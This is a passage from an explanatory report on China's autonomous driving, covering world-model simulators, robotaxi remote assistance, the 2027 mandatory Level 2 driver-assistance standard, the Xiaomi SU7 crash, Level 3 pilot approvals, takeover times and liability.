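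Baidu built Apollo World, which it unveiled on 3 November 2026, to remove this problem. Apollo World is a world model, a network that predicts how a scene will develop in response to what the car does. The fullest account is in 机器之心's *AI开始教AI开车！无人驾驶的下一场竞赛，在虚拟世界打响* (2026). The model receives the car's steering, throttle and brake commands, works out how traffic changes, and generates the camera images and lidar points that the car would get next. The driving system responds with new commands, and the cycle repeats. Software agents with their own goals control the other vehicles and the pedestrians. For example, a neighbouring car may merge if the taxi takes the ramp to an elevated road, but wait if the taxi stays at street level.

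Engineers can then vary the scene by making the traffic denser or the other drivers more aggressive, or by putting the same road in snow or a tunnel. For the left turn, they could start the bicycle half a second later, speed it up or remove it. Removing it matters because a car that has practised only with a cyclist behind the van may learn to stop for every van and never complete the turn. Apollo World can also simulate taxi trips from pick-up to drop-off, where an early mistake may cause problems several junctions later.

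Xpeng found that scenes generated from scratch could be inconsistent between runs. In the first version of its X-World simulator, bridge piers could move between two runs at the same place, and changing the weather could shift the traffic lights and alter their timing, according to Gasgoo's *XPENG Upgrades X-World With Virtual City and Real-Time Simulation* (2026). Version 1.6, from November 2026, rebuilds roads and buildings from real footage, some of it supplied by users, and generates only what changes, such as traffic and weather. Engineers can therefore run two versions of the driving software past the same roadworks before, during and after construction, and know that any difference in the results comes from the software.

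### What a simulated kilometre is worth

Apollo World can simulate up to 100,000 km of driving a day, which Baidu equates to about three years of work by a test car with a safety operator, according to Reuters' *China's Baidu launches AI model simulating road environment for robotaxis* (2026). The comparison assumes that the car covers only about 90 km a day. Yang Ze, who leads Baidu's world-model team, said that each new version of the driving model needs on average more than 700,000 km on real roads, with a safety operator aboard and no dangerous situations, before it carries passengers. Apollo World could simulate that distance in a week, while a hundred test cars at 90 km a day would need about eleven weeks to drive it.

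Baidu still describes the road test as the condition for release, and there is a good statistical reason to keep it. If a car covers 700,000 km without a dangerous event, a standard rule of thumb gives 95 percent confidence that such events happen less than once in about 233,000 km on similar roads. A week without such an event in the simulator does not support the same kind of claim about real roads, because simulated traffic may behave differently. If the simulated cyclists are all a little too cautious, for example, more simulated driving will not correct the error.

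Simulation is much better at comparing versions of the software. If the new version hits a bicycle that the old one avoided in the same scene, engineers have found a fault worth investigating, and they can rerun the scene until they understand it. They can also test events that nobody would stage on a street. In Gasgoo's account, Wang's examples include a couple who lie down in a car's blind spot during an argument.

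To estimate how often a car will crash, a company also has to know how often each scene occurs and how real people will respond to the car. A learned simulator has the least data on rare events. In the data behind X-World, 74.8 percent of driving was normal and the car was standing still for another 21.0 percent, which leaves about 4 percent for hard braking, sharp acceleration and everything else. Baidu's criteria for a good world model include physical accuracy, meaning that skills learned in the simulator should also work on the road, according to Gasgoo's *Let AI Train AI, Baidu First Reveals Apollo World Model* (2026). That is the right test, but a company can only carry it out outside the simulator.

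Most published results don't go this far. In simulated tests, RAD-2 cut collisions by 56 percent compared with similar planners. For real roads, the abstract reports better "perceived safety" and smoother driving, but no crash rate. The carmaker Xiaomi evaluated long drives in its own simulator on internal data, according to *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026), so outsiders can't repeat the test. A convincing check would be for a company to publish a simulation-based prediction of how often its safety operators will have to intervene over the next 700,000 km, and then publish the actual count.

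Even a perfect traffic simulator wouldn't test the whole service. For example, it wouldn't show whether the backup brakes work or whether somebody answers when a car is stuck.

### When a robotaxi needs help

Suppose the van in the junction has broken down. The taxi waits for it to move, but after a while the software can't find an acceptable path, so it requests remote assistance. Other typical triggers are a police officer waving traffic through a red light, a blocked pick-up point, a passenger pressing the help button, or a car that has already stopped because of a fault.

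When a van blocks a robotaxi, a remote employee can approve a route around it, but the taxi itself still has to watch for bicycles. If a bicycle is one second away, there isn't enough time for the video to reach the employee, for the employee to react and for the command to travel back. Remote assistance can get a car moving again, but a safe design can't depend on it to prevent a crash.

If the connection drops, a car that only receives remote advice can in principle keep driving until it meets something it can't resolve, then stop and wait. Some operators may prefer to stop every car that loses contact, which protects against one risk but creates another by leaving stationary cars in traffic. A car that a remote employee is steering has lost its driver, so it must carry out a minimal-risk manoeuvre at once. In Chongqing, where the rules allow remote takeover, an operator should be able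 to explain what its cars do in the first second after losing the signal.

Staffing ratios are hard to compare because they may count different jobs. In trial guidelines of December 2023, China's transport ministry required at least one remote safety officer for every three fully driverless taxis. In 2025 Pony.ai's managers told investors they aimed to have one remote assistant per 30 cars by the end of the year. Pony.ai's fleet of 2,768 robotaxis in September 2026 would need 923 people on duty at once under the ministry's ratio and 93 under the company's target. Some of the gap may exist because an assistant who answers occasional questions is not necessarily a safety officer in the ministry's sense. Pony.ai's third-quarter results don't include the ratio it has reached.

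One person can remotely assist 30 cars if requests are rare and short. If each car needs help once in five hours and each request takes three minutes (both invented figures), 30 cars produce six requests an hour, or 18 minutes of work. But if a flooded underpass or a software fault stops all 30 cars together, the last passenger waits nearly an hour and a half. In a connection failure like the one in Wuhan, extra staff at the screens may not help, and the operator needs people who can drive out to the cars. If operators published their requests per 1,000 km, their longest waits and the number of people they can send out, readers could judge their support much better than from the ratio of cars to remote staff.

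## How to judge the driver assistance sold in ordinary cars

An ordinary car has no remote employee to call, so the driver is the only backup. A buyer therefore has to judge both how well the system steers and how it keeps the driver involved. The buyer can check, in order, the system's legal level, where it is meant to work, how it confirms that the driver's hands and eyes are engaged, what it does if the driver doesn't respond, and who has tested it.

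GB 47955-2026, the mandatory standard that takes effect on 1 January 2027, addresses all five. Regulators approved it on 27 June 2026, according to MIIT's published explanation. People's Daily Online (2026) reports that the standard was needed because products varied widely in ability, their limits were unclear, and drivers often had accidents through misuse. Most of the thresholds below come from the consultation draft of September 2025. Press reports on the final text repeat the main ones, but some details may have changed.

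### The level and the label

Nearly every system on sale is Level 2, regardless of how carmakers market it. The standard divides Level 2 into three types, which the draft defines as follows.

| Type | What it can do | Where it can work |
|---|---|---|
| Basic single-lane | Keeps its speed and its lane | Motorways and urban expressways |
| Basic multi-lane | Also changes lane when the driver starts the manoeuvre | Motorways and urban expressways |
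| Navigation-assisted | Can also start lane changes, pass obstacles and take junctions | Motorways, other roads or both |

Reports disagree about whether navigation-assisted systems must disengage before junctions. Gasgoo's *Mandatory NOA Standards Loom* (2026) says they must. But the draft requires a system that works on city streets to at least be able to drive straight across a junction. 王 (2026), in *L2强标落地*, offers a possible explanation: the system has to stop choosing its own lane changes near a junction.

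Carmakers have also used labels such as "L2.5" and "L2.9", which suggest that a car is most of the way to Level 3. The labels have no regulatory meaning, and a car sold as L2.9 needs as much supervision as any other Level 2 car. 王 expects the three official types to put an end to these labels, but on this point the draft requires only that the user instructions state which type the car has and what the driver is responsible for.

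On 16 April 2025 MIIT told representatives of nearly 60 companies not to exaggerate or advertise falsely, and to inform customers properly, according to the motoring columnist 车德钢 (2026), in *脱手五秒就报警*. Reuters, which had seen a transcript, reported that the ministry had also barred the terms "smart driving" and "autonomous driving" from advertisements for driver assistance. Huawei changed "intelligent driving" to "intelligent assisted driving", 车德钢 writes, and Tesla now calls Full Self-Driving "Tesla Assisted Driving" on its Chinese website. The new names are more accurate, but a buyer can't learn from them how the software drives.

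A promise to pay for accidents doesn't change the level either. In May 2026 BYD introduced a one-year safety guarantee for city navigation in God's Eye A and B, its two more capable systems. Gasgoo quotes BYD's chairman, Wang Chuanfu, as saying that the company was taking on the responsibilities of Levels 3 and 4 while still at Level 2. The guarantee depends on "compliant use", so a driver who stops watching the road may not be covered if the car crashes.

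### Where the system is meant to work

The draft requires a carmaker to describe the system's operating conditions item by item. For motorways, the list includes toll stations, roadworks, slip roads, tunnels, obstacles, lane width, time of day and weather. For other roads, it adds traffic lights, junctions, roundabouts and cyclists. The carmaker must also say which of these limits the system can and can't detect.

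The limits that the system can't detect matter most. If a car detects that heavy rain has taken it outside its operating conditions, it can warn the driver. Otherwise it may keep driving as before, and only a driver who knows the limit will take over in time.

The carmaker has to publish instructions, for example on its website, that cover the system's abilities, weaknesses and operating limits, so a buyer can read them before paying. Night driving, rain, faded lane markings and roadworks are worth looking up. If the only guidance is to "take care in complex conditions", the buyer still doesn't know where the system stops working.

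### Hands and eyes

Above 10 km/h, the car must monitor the driver's hands and eyes, and the driver can't switch off either check. The draft sets a deadline for each warning in a navigation-assisted system.

| Stage | Hands off the wheel | Eyes off the road |
|---|---|---|
| First prompt | After 5 seconds, or 10 if the car can see that the driver is watching the road | After 5 seconds |
| Stronger prompt | 10 seconds later | 3 seconds later |
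| Order to take control immediately | Not required | 5 seconds later |
| Car starts bringing itself to a stop | 10 seconds later | 10 seconds later |
| Longest total | 25 or 30 seconds | 23 seconds |

Headlines about the final standard differ, probably because there are two limits for the first hands-off prompt. 南方网 reported a warning after ten seconds, while 车德钢 and 王 reported five.

These rules would have made a difference in both drunk-driving cases described earlier. Duan slept for about an hour on the motorway, but a camera watching his eyes would have started the sequence within five seconds. Wang's device imitated hands on the wheel, which has no effect on a camera that watches the eyes. The system also can't start unless someone is in the driver's seat with the belt fastened.

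The rules are much less useful against short lapses. A driver who looks at a phone for four seconds gets no prompt, and at 120 km/h the car covers 133 metres in that time. In the full 23 seconds before it begins to stop, it covers about 770 metres. A camera also can't detect whether a driver who is looking at the road is paying attention to it.

The official test of eye monitoring is fairly easy. It uses at least three adults, none of whom has noticeable facial hair or wears glasses, a hat or a mask. A pass therefore doesn't show that the camera works through sunglasses. A buyer can check this during a test drive, while the car is parked, with the salesperson's help.

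The draft standard also requires user training. Each time the car starts, it must check that the driver has completed the training, either by biometric recognition or through an account login. The login is weaker evidence, because a relative can drive while the owner is still logged in. At least once every 30 days, the driver must also confirm having read and understood the instructions. This can be done only while the car is stationary, and it takes two separate actions so that one careless tap isn't enough.

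### When the driver does not respond

Under the draft, a navigation-assisted system must have a risk mitigation function that switches on the hazard lights, keeps warning the driver and brings the car to a stop. If the car stops in its own lane, it must brake no harder than 4 metres per second squared unless it has to avoid a collision. Within that limit, a car travelling at 120 km/h needs at least 139 metres to stop.

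If the system can propose or start its own lane changes, the function must also be able to change lanes on a motorway so that the car can reach the hard shoulder. The car may still stop in a live lane, as Duan's did, if the system determines that moving over would be more dangerous.

The two basic types don't need this function. They must keep up their strongest warning for at least ten seconds and then lock themselves for 30 minutes, but they don't have to stop the car. A buyer choosing a cheap model should therefore ask what it does if the driver is unconscious, because two cars that meet the standard may behave quite differently.

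Navigation-assisted systems have lockouts too. One activation of the risk mitigation function, or three stronger prompts within half an hour, disables the assistance for at least 30 minutes. The draft ties the lockout to the current ignition cycle, so it is unclear whether a driver could clear it by restarting the car.

Covering the camera disables automatic lane changes. Some drivers hang weights on the steering wheel instead, and traffic police in several places checked for the weights at toll stations during the 2026 National Day holiday, according to 车德钢. The penalty was three licence points and a 200 yuan fine.

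### A warning two to four seconds before impact

On the night of 29 March 2025 a Xiaomi SU7 hit a concrete barrier on a motorway in Anhui province, and three university students died. Roadworks had closed the car's side of the road and diverted traffic onto the opposite carriageway. Xiaomi published a log of the journey three days later.

| Time | Event in Xiaomi's log |
|---|---|
| 22:27:17 | Navigation-assisted driving on, at 116 km/h |
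| 22:28:17 | Mild distraction alert |
| 22:36:48 | Alert that the driver's hands are off the wheel |
| 22:44:24 | Obstacle warning; the car begins to slow down |
| 22:44:25 | The driver takes over, steering and braking |
| 22:44:26 to 22:44:28 | The car hits the barrier |

The driver responded about one second after the warning, which is fast. Xiaomi said the last speed it could confirm before the impact was about 97 km/h.

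At 116 km/h a car travels 32.2 metres a second. Between the warning and the impact it slowed somewhat, so it covered roughly 60 metres if two seconds passed and 120 metres if four did. The distance it needed to stop is

stopping distance = speed × reaction time + speed² ÷ (2 × braking)

With hard braking of 8 metres per second squared on a dry road, the formula gives these distances:

| Speed | Reaction of 1 second | 2 seconds | 3 seconds |
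|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 34 m | 51 m | 67 m |
| 80 km/h | 53 m | 75 m | 98 m |
| 116 km/h | 97 m | 129 m | 162 m |

Even a driver who reacted in one second and braked perfectly would have needed 97 metres and about five seconds to stop. Stopping in time was impossible if the barrier was 60 metres away, and just possible at 120 metres if the driver braked very hard almost at once. According to the log, the driver pressed the brake pedal 31 percent down and then 38 percent while also steering, which is hardly surprising given that they had a second to work out why the road was blocked.

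The car's speed fell by 19 km/h in two to four seconds, an average deceleration of 1.3 to 2.6 metres per second squared, far below what its brakes could do. The SU7 in the crash was the standard version, without lidar, and Xiaomi said that the car's automatic emergency braking did not respond to obstacles such as traffic cones and water-filled barriers.

Xiaomi supplied all of these figures, and the log records times only to the whole second, while a car at that speed travels 16 metres in half a second. The conclusion doesn't depend on exact times, though, because a warning that arrives when the software first recognises an obstacle comes too late whenever the software recognises it late, which is also when the driver most needs it. At motorway speed, the only reliable protection is a driver who sees the roadworks signs and slows down before any warning.

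The new monitoring rules alone probably would not have prevented the crash, because two alerts in 17 minutes are too few to trigger the lockout. Better obstacle detection might have prevented it. Both 王 and 车德钢 report that, at 80 km/h, a car must recognise a stationary obstacle 120 metres away and slow down for it. Stopping within 120 metres at that speed takes only gentle braking, and a driver who took three seconds to react would still have room to stop. At 116 km/h, 120 metres would not be enough for a driver who took two seconds to react.

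### What the official tests cover

The standard combines track tests, road tests and an inspection of the carmaker's documents. 车德钢 counts 46 extreme scenarios on the closed track. These are some of the tests in the draft:

| Test | Set-up |
|---|---|
| Roadworks | A row of cones closes the lane, with warning signs before it |
| Box in the road | A brown cardboard box, 50 cm on each side, lies in the middle of the lane |
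| Overturned car | A car lies on its side across the lane |
| Car cutting in | A car driving 50 km/h slower moves in, 1.5 seconds from a collision |
| Car ahead swerving away | The car in front leaves the lane 3 seconds before reaching a stationary car |
| Child at a junction | The test car turns left while a child-sized dummy crosses at 5 km/h |

In most of these scenarios, the car must avoid a collision while the assistance is on. For the cardboard box, it can instead slow to a safe impact speed. If the system works at night, testers repeat many of the obstacle scenarios in the dark. The roadworks test resembles the Xiaomi crash quite closely, but an important difference is that the test site has all the required signs, which real roadworks sometimes lack.

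Most of the obstacle tests use the highest speed the driver can set. This is stricter than testing every car at 80 km/h, but a carmaker can make the tests easier by lowering the system's top speed. A lower top speed might well be a good result, but it means that two cars with the same certificate may have passed at different speeds.

Testers run each track test only once, so a system that avoids the box eight times out of ten would have an 80 percent chance of passing, and the certificate wouldn't show that it hits the box the other two times. A long series of tests partly makes up for this. If all 46 applied to one car, it would need to succeed about 98.5 percent of the time in each to have an even chance of passing them all at the first attempt. But carmakers know the scenarios in advance and can practise them.

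The draft requires at least 72 hours of testing on public roads. For a system that works day and night, at least 48 hours must be in daylight and at least 24 after dark. The routes must include heavy and light traffic, tunnels, low sun and, away from motorways, faded or missing lane markings. If we assume an average speed of 60 km/h, 72 hours is 4,320 km. By the rule of thumb used earlier for Baidu's road tests, a trouble-free run of that length shows with 95 percent confidence only that serious trouble occurs less than once per 1,440 km on average. Many owners drive that far in a month or two, so passing the road test doesn't show that a system is safe, though the test can expose an obviously bad one.

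The documents cover what testers can't easily stage, such as how the design handles foreseeable misuse and component failures. The carmaker must explain its safety measures, state how far the sensors can detect objects, and maintain its safety processes throughout the vehicle's life. If it relies on simulation, it must also show that the simulator matches reality. This part of the assessment depends heavily on what the company discloses and how hard the inspector questions it.

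Carmakers also helped write the standard. The drafters included Xiaomi, BYD, Tesla, Xpeng and an affiliate of Huawei, according to Internet Info Agency's *Draft Mandatory National Standard for Level 2 ADAS Released* (2026). Their involvement is normal, because technical standards need people who know the systems, but it is a reason to treat the standard as a minimum. MIIT also calls its requirements a baseline, although it says in its explanation that they cover operating conditions, driver monitoring and user information in more detail than UN R171, the United Nations regulation on driver assistance.

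According to Gasgoo, Xiao Lingyun, an official at China's product recall centre, said that current tests largely follow standards, while drivers meet non-standard conditions every day. Xiao also said that systems still need to get better at recognising irregular objects. Regulators are collecting accident reports to turn into future tests, which should help, but these tests can only cover a problem after it has appeared in an accident.

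### Which cars must comply, and when

The start date of 1 January 2027 applies first to new models. The draft phases in the other requirements:

| | Everything except data recording | Data recording as well |
|---|---|---|
| Models seeking approval for the first time | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| Models that already have approval | January 2028 | January 2029 |

A new car bought in mid-2027 may therefore belong to an older model that doesn't yet meet the standard. The dates apply to models seeking or holding approval and don't require carmakers to refit cars they have already sold. About 61 million passenger cars in China had Level 2 assistance by August 2026, including 15 million with navigation-assisted driving, according to an MIIT official cited by Gasgoo.

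The data recorder is worth waiting for because it stores information while the assistance is switching off as well as while it is on. In the Xiaomi crash, the driver took over about a second before a fatal impact, and the public had only the company's account of that second. Under the draft, the assistance can't start unless the recorder is ready, and the recorder must protect certain data from being overwritten.

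BYD said in July 2026 that it was among the first companies certified under the new standard, according to 观点网's *工信部发布首个L2辅助驾驶强制性国标 2027年1月1日起实施* (2026). A buyer should still ask which model and which of BYD's three God's Eye systems the certificate covers.

### Tests after a software update

A carmaker can change how a car drives by remotely updating its software, so a good test result may no longer apply. In February 2025 MIIT and the market regulator tightened their control of product admission, recalls and software updates for cars with combined assistance, as CMS's *MIIT and SAMR Further Strengthening the Administration of Automobile Product Admission* explains. Reuters reported that the ministry told carmakers at the April meeting that they would now need approval to use remote updates to test and improve assistance in customers' cars.

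In September 2025 the market regulator announced that Xiaomi would recall 116,887 standard SU7s because their motorway assistance might not adequately recognise, warn of or handle some extreme situations. Xiaomi fixed the problem with a software update. An update can introduce a fault, but it is also the quickest way to remove one from so many cars, so regulators can't simply discourage updates.

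The draft lets a carmaker change the software version without repeating the tests if performance stays the same. Other changes may require more tests of whatever they affect. A test report is therefore much more useful if it includes the software version.

### Independent tests

The best-known independent test in China took place in July 2025. Dongchedi, a car-information platform that grew out of the internet company ByteDance, worked with the state broadcaster CCTV to test 36 cars in 15 dangerous situations, six on a closed stretch of real motorway and nine in city conditions. The motorway situations included night-time roadworks, a crashed car in the dark and a vehicle ahead that suddenly swerved to avoid an obstacle.

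No car passed all six motorway tests. The Tesla Model 3 and Model X came closest, passing five each. The results embarrassed Chinese brands that had advertised their systems as the most advanced in the country.

Harmony Intelligent Mobility, the group of car brands that use Huawei's technology, said it would not comment on the "so-called test". Other critics objected that some cars faced a harder task because speeds and distances varied between runs. This is a serious objection to the ranking, because in the test with the swerving vehicle, a car following ten metres further back at 116 km/h has an extra third of a second to respond.

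The tests also included too few runs to rank the cars reliably. Each car attempted each situation once, making 216 runs in all on the motorway. A system that succeeds eight times out of ten has only a 26 percent chance of passing six such tests in a row, so a car that passed four may be no worse than one that passed five. The broad result is much more reliable than the ranking. None of the 36 cars handled all six plausible motorway hazards, which gives drivers good reason to keep watching the road.

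Euro NCAP's *Assisted Driving* (2026), the European safety body's protocol for testing motorway and interurban systems, addresses part of the carmakers' complaint. It makes the test procedure public and encourages manufacturers to confirm, before testing begins, that they are satisfied with how the laboratory has set up their cars. Carmakers would find it harder to dismiss a Chinese test that did the same, repeated each hazard several times and published the software version beside each score.

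## How to judge a Level 3 claim

Every car in Dongchedi's test needed a driver watching the road. In a Level 3 car, the driver may look away while the system is driving but must take over when prompted. Companies and news reports use words like "licence", "approval" and "ready" for four different stages on the way to Level 3.

| Stage | Who decides | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware said to be ready for Level 3 | The carmaker | Nothing new: the driver must still watch the road |
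| Local test permit | Local authorities | Tests on designated roads |
| National product admission | MIIT | So far, use by one approved company per model, on a few roads |
| Private use | National regulators | An owner may look away while the system is driving |

He Xiaopeng's promise of "true L3" by the end of 2025 was about what Xpeng's cars would be able to do. The first two Level 3 models that MIIT admitted, in December 2025, were both from other companies. *China Grants First Open Road Permits to Two L3 Self-Driving EVs* (Wu, 2025) quotes an official at BAIC BluePark, the electric-car company behind one of the two models, as saying that earlier "L3 licenses" had only been trial permits for designated roads.

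Product admission is also easy to overstate. The conditions attached to the approvals are much narrower than some reports suggest. Malay Mail's *China approves first two level-3 autonomous driving cars from state-owned automakers* (2025) described the two models as "ready for mass adoption". When three of the cars received special number plates later that month, Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Issues First Batch of L3 Dedicated License Plates* (2025) hailed a move to "official mass production".

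### The first two approved models

MIIT announced both admissions on 15 December 2025. In the table, the Chongqing roads come from ChinaEVHome's *China’s First L3 Autonomous Driving Models Gain Market Approval* (2025), and the Beijing roads and approved users come from the financial news site 鉅亨網.

| | Changan Deepal SL03 | BAIC Arcfox Alpha S |
|---|---|---|
| Driving system | Changan's own | Huawei's |
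| Speed ceiling | 50 km/h, in congested traffic | 80 km/h |
| Lane changes | No | No |
| Roads | In Chongqing: the Inner Ring Expressway and sections of the New Inner Ring Expressway and Yudu Avenue | In Beijing: specified sections of the Beijing–Taipei, Airport North Line and Daxing Airport expressways |
| Approved user | Chongqing Changan Chelian Technology | Beijing Chuxing Automobile Service |

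Private buyers could not use either system. The state broadcaster's CCTV News (央视新闻) explained that the public could try one only by hailing a ride. The four ministries' rules for the pilot restrict the cars to approved companies, which can't transfer a car's registration to anyone else during the pilot. Xinhua was still calling the Arcfox cars a pilot fleet in late October 2026, so private owners almost certainly still can't use Level 3 on public roads in China.

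By 16 October 2026 the Arcfox fleet had covered more than 150,000 km, according to Xinhua, which did not report how many cars there were, who measured the distance or how much of it the system drove. Regular running began in January, so the whole fleet averaged roughly 530 km a day, or less than seven hours of driving at 80 km/h. Even if nothing went wrong, one could conclude only that serious trouble occurs less than once in 50,000 km, by the rule of thumb used for Baidu's road tests. Changan reported a much larger figure of more than 5 million km of road testing before its approval (Leggett, 2025, *Changan hails L3 autonomous driving approval in China*), but that is the company's own total for development and does not cover the pilot service.

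A more basic limitation of the pilot is that it can't show whether someone who has been watching a film for half an hour would take over in time. Whenever the system is on, the safety operator in the driver's seat must monitor the car and its surroundings. The pilot rules require this employee to have at least three years' driving experience and no record of drink-driving, and a colleague elsewhere also monitors the car. These precautions are sensible, but they mean the person at the wheel is doing the job of a Level 2 driver.

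The rules make it fairly easy to stop a bad system. If the system causes two crashes for which the car is at least equally responsible, the police can alert the city, which must investigate and, if it finds a hazard, suspend that software version. One death for which the system is mainly responsible is enough to remove a car from the pilot.

### Where the later announcements belong

In October 2026 Volkswagen Group China obtained a permit to test Level 3 driving in Hefei, the capital of Anhui province. The company aims to have the technology ready by 2027, according to Global Times' *Volkswagen secures L3 testing permit as China-Germany auto innovation co-op grows* (2026). In early December BYD announced a permit to test Denza N9 SUVs at up to 120 km/h, according to TechNode's *BYD secures permit for Level 3 driving tests at 120 km/h* (2026).

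The Arcfox, with its 80 km/h limit, has product admission and carries passengers, whereas BYD's 120 km/h limit is for tests, so the higher speed doesn't show that BYD's system is more advanced. BYD has been at the test stage since at least July 2023, when it received an earlier authorisation, and in June 2024 it was among nine carmakers that MIIT chose for the national pilot, according to S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China grants approvals to nine automakers for public trials*. Twenty-nine groups applied, and of the nine chosen, only Changan's and BAIC's had a model admitted in the first batch.

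Changan's 2027 date for Level 3 mass production is a forecast. Its chief scientist, Zhang Xiaoyu, gave the date in September 2026 (Gasgoo, *Changan's Zhang Xiaoyu*, 2026), and general manager Zhao Fei repeated it in October (Gasgoo, *Zhao Fei*, 2026). Carmakers can produce cars with the necessary equipment before regulators let drivers look away from the road.

| Announcement | Stage reached | Private use? |
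|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen, October 2026 | Local test permit | No |
| BYD, December 2026 | Test permit, up to 120 km/h | No |
| Changan, mass production in 2027 | Forecast | Depends on the approval |
| Second batch of national pilots | MIIT still preparing it in late October 2026 | Not under the present pilot rules |

### Ten seconds to take over

Suppose a Level 3 car is travelling at 80 km/h on an expressway, and roadworks have closed its lane some way ahead. The person in the driver's seat is reading. A takeover should go like this:

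1. The system detects that it is about to leave its operating conditions.
2. It asks the person to take over, and carries on driving.
3. The person looks up, works out what is happening and takes the wheel.
4. The system checks that the person really has taken control, then stops driving.
5. If nobody responds in time, the car carries out a minimal-risk manoeuvre.

Under the pilot rules, the car must also check whether the person is fit to take over, and give a warning if not. It has to do this before any emergency, because a takeover request is useless if the person is asleep. The user instructions must state how long the person has to take over, which is one of the most useful numbers to ask for.

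In this example, the car gives the driver ten seconds to respond. The table shows how far the car travels in that time, and how much further it travels before stopping if the driver doesn't respond and the car brakes at 4 metres per second squared. That rate is the normal limit in the draft Level 2 standard for a car stopping in its lane.

| Speed | Distance in 10 seconds | Distance to stop afterwards | Total | Time to reach an obstacle 120 m away |
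|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 139 m | 24 m | 163 m | 8.6 s |
| 80 km/h | 222 m | 62 m | 284 m | 5.4 s |
| 120 km/h | 333 m | 139 m | 472 m | 3.6 s |

The last column uses the distance at which the new standard requires a Level 2 car travelling at 80 km/h to recognise a stationary obstacle. A Level 3 system that detected obstacles no further away than this couldn't give the driver ten seconds' notice at any of these speeds without slowing down. It would have to start braking, then prompt the driver to take over while still braking. Giving notice of the end of an approved stretch of road is much easier, because the map shows it kilometres ahead.

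Research suggests that ten seconds is enough for many drivers to take back control, but not for all. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton asked 26 people in a driving simulator to take back control on a motorway when there was no emergency. The median time was about 4.6 seconds for drivers with no other task and 6.1 seconds for drivers who had been reading. The slowest reader took about 21 seconds, in which a car at 80 km/h travels about 470 metres. People generally respond faster when they can see that the situation is urgent, but they don't necessarily respond well.

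Drivers also need time to recover full control after taking the wheel. In another simulator study, *Transition to manual* (2014), Natasha Merat and colleagues found that drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering after automation switched off. A car that checks only for hands on the wheel could therefore hand over to someone who can't yet steer steadily.

### Who is liable before, during and after the request

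The pilot rules don't shift liability for a crash from the driver to the carmaker and its suppliers, even if the system was on and within its operating conditions. When MIIT announced the admissions, 鉅亨網 incorrectly reported that liability would shift in this way.

| | Traffic offence | Compensation for a crash |
|---|---|---|
| Before the request, system on | Police penalise the safety operator, or whoever is responsible if they can establish that the system caused the offence | The insurer pays first; the approved company then pays the car's share of the rest |
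| During the request, system still on | The same | The same, but a safety operator who responds too slowly may be at fault |
| After the takeover, system off | The driver, under ordinary traffic law | Ordinary traffic law |

Each car must carry at least 5 million yuan of accident insurance on top of the compulsory policy. After paying, the approved company can reclaim money from anyone at fault, including the carmaker, the software developer and the safety operator. The carmaker may therefore end up paying, but an injured person doesn't have to prove a software fault before the approved company's insurer pays.

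The rules contain no separate provision for the seconds between the request and the takeover. The middle row of the table is based on two other provisions, one covering the time when the system is on and one requiring the safety operator to take over promptly. It's much less clear what duty, if any, a private owner would have. Zheng Fei, a researcher at the Sustainable Transport Innovation Center, told CCTV News that the law still had to settle whether taking over is a right or a duty.

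The hardest case would be a crash just after the driver takes over. Ordinary traffic law applies because the system is off, even if the system handed over far too late. The evidence is better than in the Xiaomi crash, because companies must upload video within two hours of the accident, normally covering at least the 15 seconds before it. If the system gives ten seconds' notice, the video would include the start of the takeover request as long as the crash came within five seconds of the end of that notice. A company that withholds required information without good reason is responsible for the accident.

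An injured person can also sue the manufacturer or seller if a defect caused the crash. According to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*, the Supreme People's Court confirmed this in a September 2026 opinion, which also lets courts order companies to hand over driving records. Zhao explains in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* that such opinions guide judges in applying existing law and don't create new law.

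According to MLex's *China seeks feedback on road-safety law revision covering autonomous vehicles* (2026), the draft road traffic law would hold the manufacturer or importer responsible for traffic offences committed while the automated function is on, unless the company proves that the function had nothing to do with the offence. This covers penalties for offences and wouldn't make the manufacturer pay for every crash. The draft's chapter on automated driving doesn't mention takeover requests, so if the legislature passed it unchanged, it would still be unclear who was at fault when an owner looked up after eight seconds and hit the cones.

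### Whether to skip Level 3

Fu Bingfeng, who runs the day-to-day operations of the China Association of Automobile Manufacturers, supports the gradual approach. Fu told Wu that MIIT would keep issuing permits as products matured, and urged carmakers to use the pilot to improve their safety checks. Changan hopes to extend its system to more roads through remote updates as policy allows. A motorway jam is a good place to start because it is where drivers would most like to read, the cars are slow, the road is mapped, and the surrounding cars are also stopping in their lanes.

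Carmakers might also have to add some of the backup systems at Level 3 that they can leave out at Level 2. A draft of the mandatory safety standard for Levels 3 and 4 would bring Level 3 systems closer to Level 4 in capability, according to *China drafts new safety standards for autonomous driving systems* (2026). The final standard takes effect in July 2027.

Waymo made the best-known case for skipping Level 3. John Krafcik, then its chief executive, told reporters in 2017 that the company had abandoned a motorway system that relied on drivers to take over. Its cameras had filmed test users napping, putting on make-up and using their phones. Krafcik argued that people who stop paying attention lose track of the situation, so they are least able to take over when the car most needs them. Waymo has a commercial interest in this view because it went on to build driverless taxis, but the simulator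 results also support it.

Carmakers' timetables are another argument for skipping Level 3. Yang Dongsheng, a senior vice president at BYD, expects commercial Level 3 in 2028 and more advanced automation perhaps one or two years later, TechNode reported. If he is right, carmakers and regulators would be putting a lot of work into takeovers for a product that might soon be out of date. This argument is weaker than Krafcik's because it depends on forecasts, and Xpeng's promise for 2025 shows how unreliable those can be. In addition, Changan's prediction of Level 4 in 2028 is about commercial operations, which wouldn't replace a system in a private car.

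The dispute depends mostly on whether the car can reliably reach a safe state when the person in the driver's seat doesn't respond to a takeover request. If it can, a slow response is only an inconvenience, and the carmaker has done much of the work for Level 4. Otherwise, the safety of everyone nearby depends on that person responding in time. Stopping safely from 50 km/h in a jam looks achievable, so the case for Level 3 is fairly strong there. At 120 km/h the car needs to foresee trouble almost half a kilometre ahead, and stopping in a live lane is far more dangerous. To support a claim at that speed, a carmaker should publish how often its cars request a takeover, how long people take to respond and how often the car has to stop by itself. These figures should come from trials in which the person in the driver's seat was looking away from the road.

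## What a driverless permit allows

Changan and BAIC needed national product admission before their Level 3 cars could carry passengers. Robotaxis have mostly got onto public roads through city permits instead. A company can hold several of these permits before any regulator has approved its car for sale, and each permit allows something different.

Cities work from national rules that MIIT and the ministries of public security and transport put into effect in September 2021. A company signs a declaration that its activity is safe and attaches evidence. A joint group of city departments confirms the declaration, and the traffic police issue temporary number plates for named roads and dates. News reports usually call the confirmed declaration and the plates together a licence or a permit.

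### From test plates to fares

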